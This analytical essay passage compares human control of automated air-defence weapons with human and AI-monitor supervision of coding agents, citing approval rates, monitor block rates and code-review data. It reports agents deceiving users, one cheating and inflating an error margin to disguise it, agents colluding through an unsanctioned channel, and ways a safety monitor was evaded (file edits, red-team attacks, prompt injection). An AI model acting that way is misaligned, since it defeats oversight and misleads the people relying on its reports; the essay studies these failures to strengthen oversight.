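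Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that a minimum standard based on what existing weapons achieve, probably the first place a ministry would look, would build in past failures. They catalogued automated functions in 28 air-defence systems and studied five shootdowns, including the two Patriot cases. In their account, armed forces automated one task after another until operators had little to do but faced an impossibly complex job when they were needed. The few seconds crews get for a veto then came to seem normal, although no government had ever publicly defended them as enough.

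Bode and Watts also believe that control at the point of use matters most, because limits on where and when a weapon operates can fail. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* puts more weight on control that designers and campaign planners exercise earlier. The Tornado case supports both views. Designers could have tightened the missile criteria years before, but because they hadn't, only someone at the console with better information could have saved the aircraft.

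All five cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often operators of these systems lack real control. A crew that correctly refused to fire would seldom make the news. The catalogue also relies on public sources, which contain little about training and procedures. Still, the cases show that a system can be in service for decades without meeting the standard its users claim for it.

To meet this objection, a government would set the numbers by first establishing how long a trained person needs to question a label, then checking whether the weapon allows that much time. If an existing system failed, the government would have to change the system's design or use rather than lower the pass mark. Bode and Watts say operators need three things besides a way to abort: an understanding of how the system selects targets and where it is weak, an understanding of the situation, and the ability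 to scrutinise the machine's choices. For the third, they recommend sources of information independent of the system. The information requirement would then have to include such sources, and a second screen fed by the same faulty track wouldn't qualify.

### Whether reliable supervision is possible

Hawley goes further and, in a passage that Bode and Watts quote, calls reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, many crews would fail the competence test however carefully engineers designed their consoles. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight corrects errors less well when decisions are urgent and information is incomplete, which is when people most want it. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that some weapons that must react at superhuman speed, such as ships' self-defence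 systems, work better without a human in the loop.

Hawley's conditions for prudent use, which include much better training, suggest that he doesn't consider supervision worthless. Supervision can also catch enough errors to be useful without catching all of them. In the earlier worked example, an operator who caught one wrong label in five prevented ten of the 50 errors in every 1,000 tracks. That may be worth having, provided nobody describes it as a safeguard against every error.

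His doubt would mainly change what happens after a failed test. A ministry that expects supervision to work would send the crew back for more training and keep the weapon in use. If the crew can't supervise reliably, testers should rate the weapon by how it performs without human help, and commanders should use it only where they would accept that performance. A battery might remain in automatic mode against ballistic missiles in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, but not beside a busy air corridor, even with an operator at the console. Commanders would have to make sure friendly aircraft actually stayed out of the closed airspace, as the F/A-18 shootdown showed.

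## Supervising AI agents

Companies that use AI agents can have people check the agents more carefully, or they can give agents only work whose results they would accept unchecked. A commander whose crew can't reliably catch a weapon's mistakes faces much the same choice. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests the result, often in dozens of steps. The programmer can approve each step in advance, watch and interrupt, or review the finished work. A second AI system can do some of this checking.

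### Approving each action

An approval prompt shows the command an agent is about to run and waits for the user to allow or refuse it, as Patriot waits for its operator in semi-automatic mode. The agent now writes the commands, and the user has to judge whether each one is safe, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate can't show this by itself, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

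In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

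The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a programmer who could erase an employer's customer records. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to judge than an ambiguous radar track.

Many users reduce the work of approving commands by exempting some of them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

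People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but a plan also shows what the agent will do next, which a single command seldom does.

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. An employer can learn little from approval rates alone, so trying this with coding agents would require mixing in harmless test prompts that look dangerous, like the false tracks in an air-defence exercise.

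### Watching and interrupting

A user who lets an agent run without approvals has a job closer to that of a crew in automatic mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

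Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively. That may be right, but these users may also give the agent longer jobs, and longer turns offer more chances to interrupt. The most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that users notice when work is going badly, but not whether they would notice one harmful command among hundreds of harmless ones.

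Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. An agent that signals when it is unsure provides some of the coordination that joint activity needs and that Patriot's crews lacked. But an agent can ask for help only when it detects uncertainty in the task, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

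OpenAI makes the competing agent Codex. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and their other duties leave them less.

Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Someone had to follow the work well enough to see that it needed redirecting and know how to redirect it.

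OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure also covers only successes. It can't show how many of them would have failed without the intervention, or how many failed tasks a more attentive researcher could have helped to succeed.

People seem to be less involved in the work that needs them most. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Anthropic examined agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The two companies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

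### Reviewing the finished work

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

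The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level because there were also more developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The numbers in the table are approximate because they come from applying the human percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

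| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person commented on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the record does not show whether they did.

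The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden, large increase in faulty code. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults, or the human reviews they replaced may never have caught many. Some harm may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses outages, code that is hard to maintain, and many defects. Code review also teaches colleagues how a program works, so if fewer people have read the code, fewer will understand it when it fails. Bainbridge described a similar lack of knowledge among operators when automation failed.

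These results come from one company that had no limit on its spending on AI tools and whose developers chose when to start using them. He and his colleagues consider the results an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company measured success by counting merged pull requests, which showed the doubling but not who had checked the work.

A small sample of public projects suggests that the company is not unusual. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written pull requests that established GitHub projects merged in May and early June 2026. On GitHub, 44% of them had no review by a person, though the programmers who ran the agents may have read the changes before the merge without leaving a record.

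### How agents differ from weapons

The Patriot system could not show its crew why it had labelled a Tornado aircraft as a missile. An AI agent can describe its plan, answer questions about it and summarise what it did. This ought to make the agent much easier to observe, but the agent also generates these explanations, and they can be wrong.

METR, the nonprofit that ran the 2025 study of developers' speed, has collected cases of agents misbehaving. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that about 25 of the 44 incidents analysed involved deception, and five involved actions that could fool a user even on closer review. It also describes an agent that cheated on a task and then widened a margin of error to make its answer look plausible. METR was studying misbehaviour, so these numbers don't measure how often agents mislead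 people in ordinary use.

They do suggest that a reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the agent. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, which ranks ways of working with coding agents, describes a shift from people checking the work towards evidence that the agent can produce, such as passed tests and screenshots. This saves time, and a test is harder to dispute than a summary. But the level of autonomy does not show who wrote the test. If the agent wrote both the test and the code, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the reviewer is in the same position as a missile crew whose two screens display the same false track.

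People can undo much of what AI agents do. A programmer, for example, can usually restore the previous version of a file. In a sample of 998,481 agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Review after the fact is therefore far more useful for agents than for weapons, whose damage cannot be undone, as long as somebody notices a mistake before other work depends on it.

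Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions. At the same rate, an agent that took 500 actions would take four irreversible ones. Anthropic's own AI classified the actions, looking at each in isolation, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If software could reliably pick out the irreversible actions, it could ask the user to approve only those four, and the user would be more likely to read four prompts than 500.

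An agent can also wait for a decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but a coding agent that needs permission can stay idle until its user returns. The pressure to decide quickly comes from the work being delayed and from targets like the one at He's software company. A manager can relax a target, so this pressure is easier to reduce than the pressure on a crew facing an incoming missile.

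Supervision becomes harder when one person oversees many agents that also affect one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated through an unsanctioned channel. A supervisor who reads each agent's commands separately can miss what the agents are doing together, much as no single crew member on the Gettysburg could see how several small faults combined.

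### The case for AI monitors

Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that keeping a person in the loop to review every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an AI monitor that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

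The strongest evidence for the monitor comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers. Given the same dangerous commands, the monitor blocked 937, or 89%, and it did no worse late in a session than early. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the monitor agreed:

| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

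If either the testers or the monitor could have stopped a command, the testers would have added six to the 937 that the monitor blocked, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least useful where a backup was needed. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the errors were independent, would have overestimated the share stopped.

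In real use, a person might do better or worse than this. They may look at a command less closely if they know a monitor has already passed it, or more closely if they see only a few prompts a day.

Anthropic also reports weaker evidence from real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve each step by hand. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

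The other result concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will follow them. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a monitor. The monitor had almost nothing left to stop, so the test shows that the models resisted these attacks but gives very little evidence of what the monitor added.

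Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that a monitor is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of results a company has published about its own product.

### The monitor as another part of the system

Cognitive systems engineers would expect an automated monitor to change people's work as well as reduce it. Like the agents it monitors, it works well only within certain limits, and its users need to know roughly what those limits are.

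The edge seems to depend heavily on the kind of case. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of an earlier version of the monitor on 128 situations in which it was unclear whether the user had permitted an action. The monitor failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have blocked, many of them because the agent made the change by editing a file, which the monitor did not check. This result doesn't contradict the 11% figure, because the monitor has changed since then and ambiguous permissions are a different problem from clearly dangerous commands. But a company that knew only the 11% figure would have a poor idea of how the monitor handles ambiguous cases.

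Anthropic's improvements to its monitor fit the critique well. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with invented examples of agents misbehaving. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether an agent is about to publish code somewhere public or private. The same command can be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. The share of attacks the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. Like the battery that lacked the IFF codes and a proper link to headquarters, the monitor had been judging actions without facts that somebody else had.

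The repair had a small drawback. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, though it caught about half of those the old one had missed. Users who had learned which attacks the monitor reliably stopped would have had to relearn some of them.

When the monitor blocks a command, the agent often finds a safer way to continue, but sometimes it asks the user for permission. The testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the monitor would have blocked. If users approved the agent's requests as often, most of the monitor's benefit would disappear. They will probably take more care, because requests after a block are rare and come with a warning. Anthropic also designed the monitor never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

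After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of each action. This is sensible, since repeated blocks suggest that something unusual is going on. But it also returns the work to the user at the hardest moment, when he or she may not have followed the session for hours. Applying Woods's idea of graceful extensibility would mean asking whether the user has the time and knowledge to spare. A user running ten agents may have nine others waiting, and so may lack the time to read back through the session that someone running only one would have.

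Mode confusion can also occur with AI agents. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any rule that lets an agent run nearly every command without asking, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. If the monitor never approves an action, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. A user who leaves it expecting to approve each step may have forgotten a rule, written months earlier, that now lets the agent run most commands with neither a prompt nor a monitor. A clear message when the user switches modes would help, as one might have helped the director who readied his launchers.

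The gain in safety may not last if companies use it to take on more work. In the experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the monitor's 116. If a company replaced human approval with the monitor and then ran eight times as many agents on similar work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. The law of stretched systems predicts a change in that direction. Anthropic already reports that people in business teams who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

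The monitor can still be worthwhile. A 25% increase is much smaller than an eightfold one, and the company would get much more work done for the same number of failures. The critique concerns what else the company must do. Somebody has to write the monitor's rules, check a sample of the actions it allowed, retest it after each update and watch for patterns across many agents. These jobs need people who understand the work in detail, and those people may be the reviewers who no longer have time to comment on code.

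### What "human in the loop" promises

Anthropic estimates that 73% of the agent actions it sampled had a human in the loop in some way. As with missile crews, "human in the loop" covers both people who check carefully and people who approve everything.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often serves to make a product look safe, as "greenwashing" makes one look environmentally friendly. They point out that "the loop" has two meanings. A colleague kept in the loop receives information and usually has nothing to do, while a person in a control loop is expected to act. A company can satisfy the first meaning by sending someone a notification while its customers assume the second.

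Critics also object to the image of a loop. Sheridan's robots had a real loop, because commands went out to the machine and sensor readings came back. Software that decides on a loan takes in information from many sources and does not routinely send the outcome back to them. This objection is weaker for coding agents, which run a command, receive the result and act on it while the user watches. A user who stops an agent and corrects it is in a loop much like Sheridan's.

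Their practical test for the phrase "human in the loop" works for both kinds of system. It asks what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is evidence for it. If the person has no evident effect, Wilson and colleagues call the claim humanwashing. OpenAI's researchers would probably pass, since more than half of the longer successful tasks involved an intervention, though the size of the effect is unknown. The approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment had a small but measurable effect. There is no evidence either way for the silent approvals at He's software company.

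The test has a gap, because a person can have an effect that makes matters worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. A company would therefore have to show that its human reviewers improve the results, not just record how often they step in.

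Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act appears to set a higher standard by requiring effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Most coding agents fall outside that class, but results from them help test what such a duty can achieve. A person who refuses 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands is overseeing the agent and can stop it, but few people would call that oversight effective.

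Wilson and colleagues write that the legal meaning of the requirement is not yet clear. If regulators and courts look mainly at whether a trained person could intervene, a company might comply with an arrangement that catches very few problems. Other rules can encourage such arrangements. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside those protections even if the person changes nothing.

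A regulator could give "effective" a clearer meaning by adapting the competence test for missile crews. Companies would plant errors among the decisions their staff review, and repeat the test late in a shift. If the staff did badly, the company would need another safeguard. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, so that less depends on whether a person or a monitor notices a wrong command.
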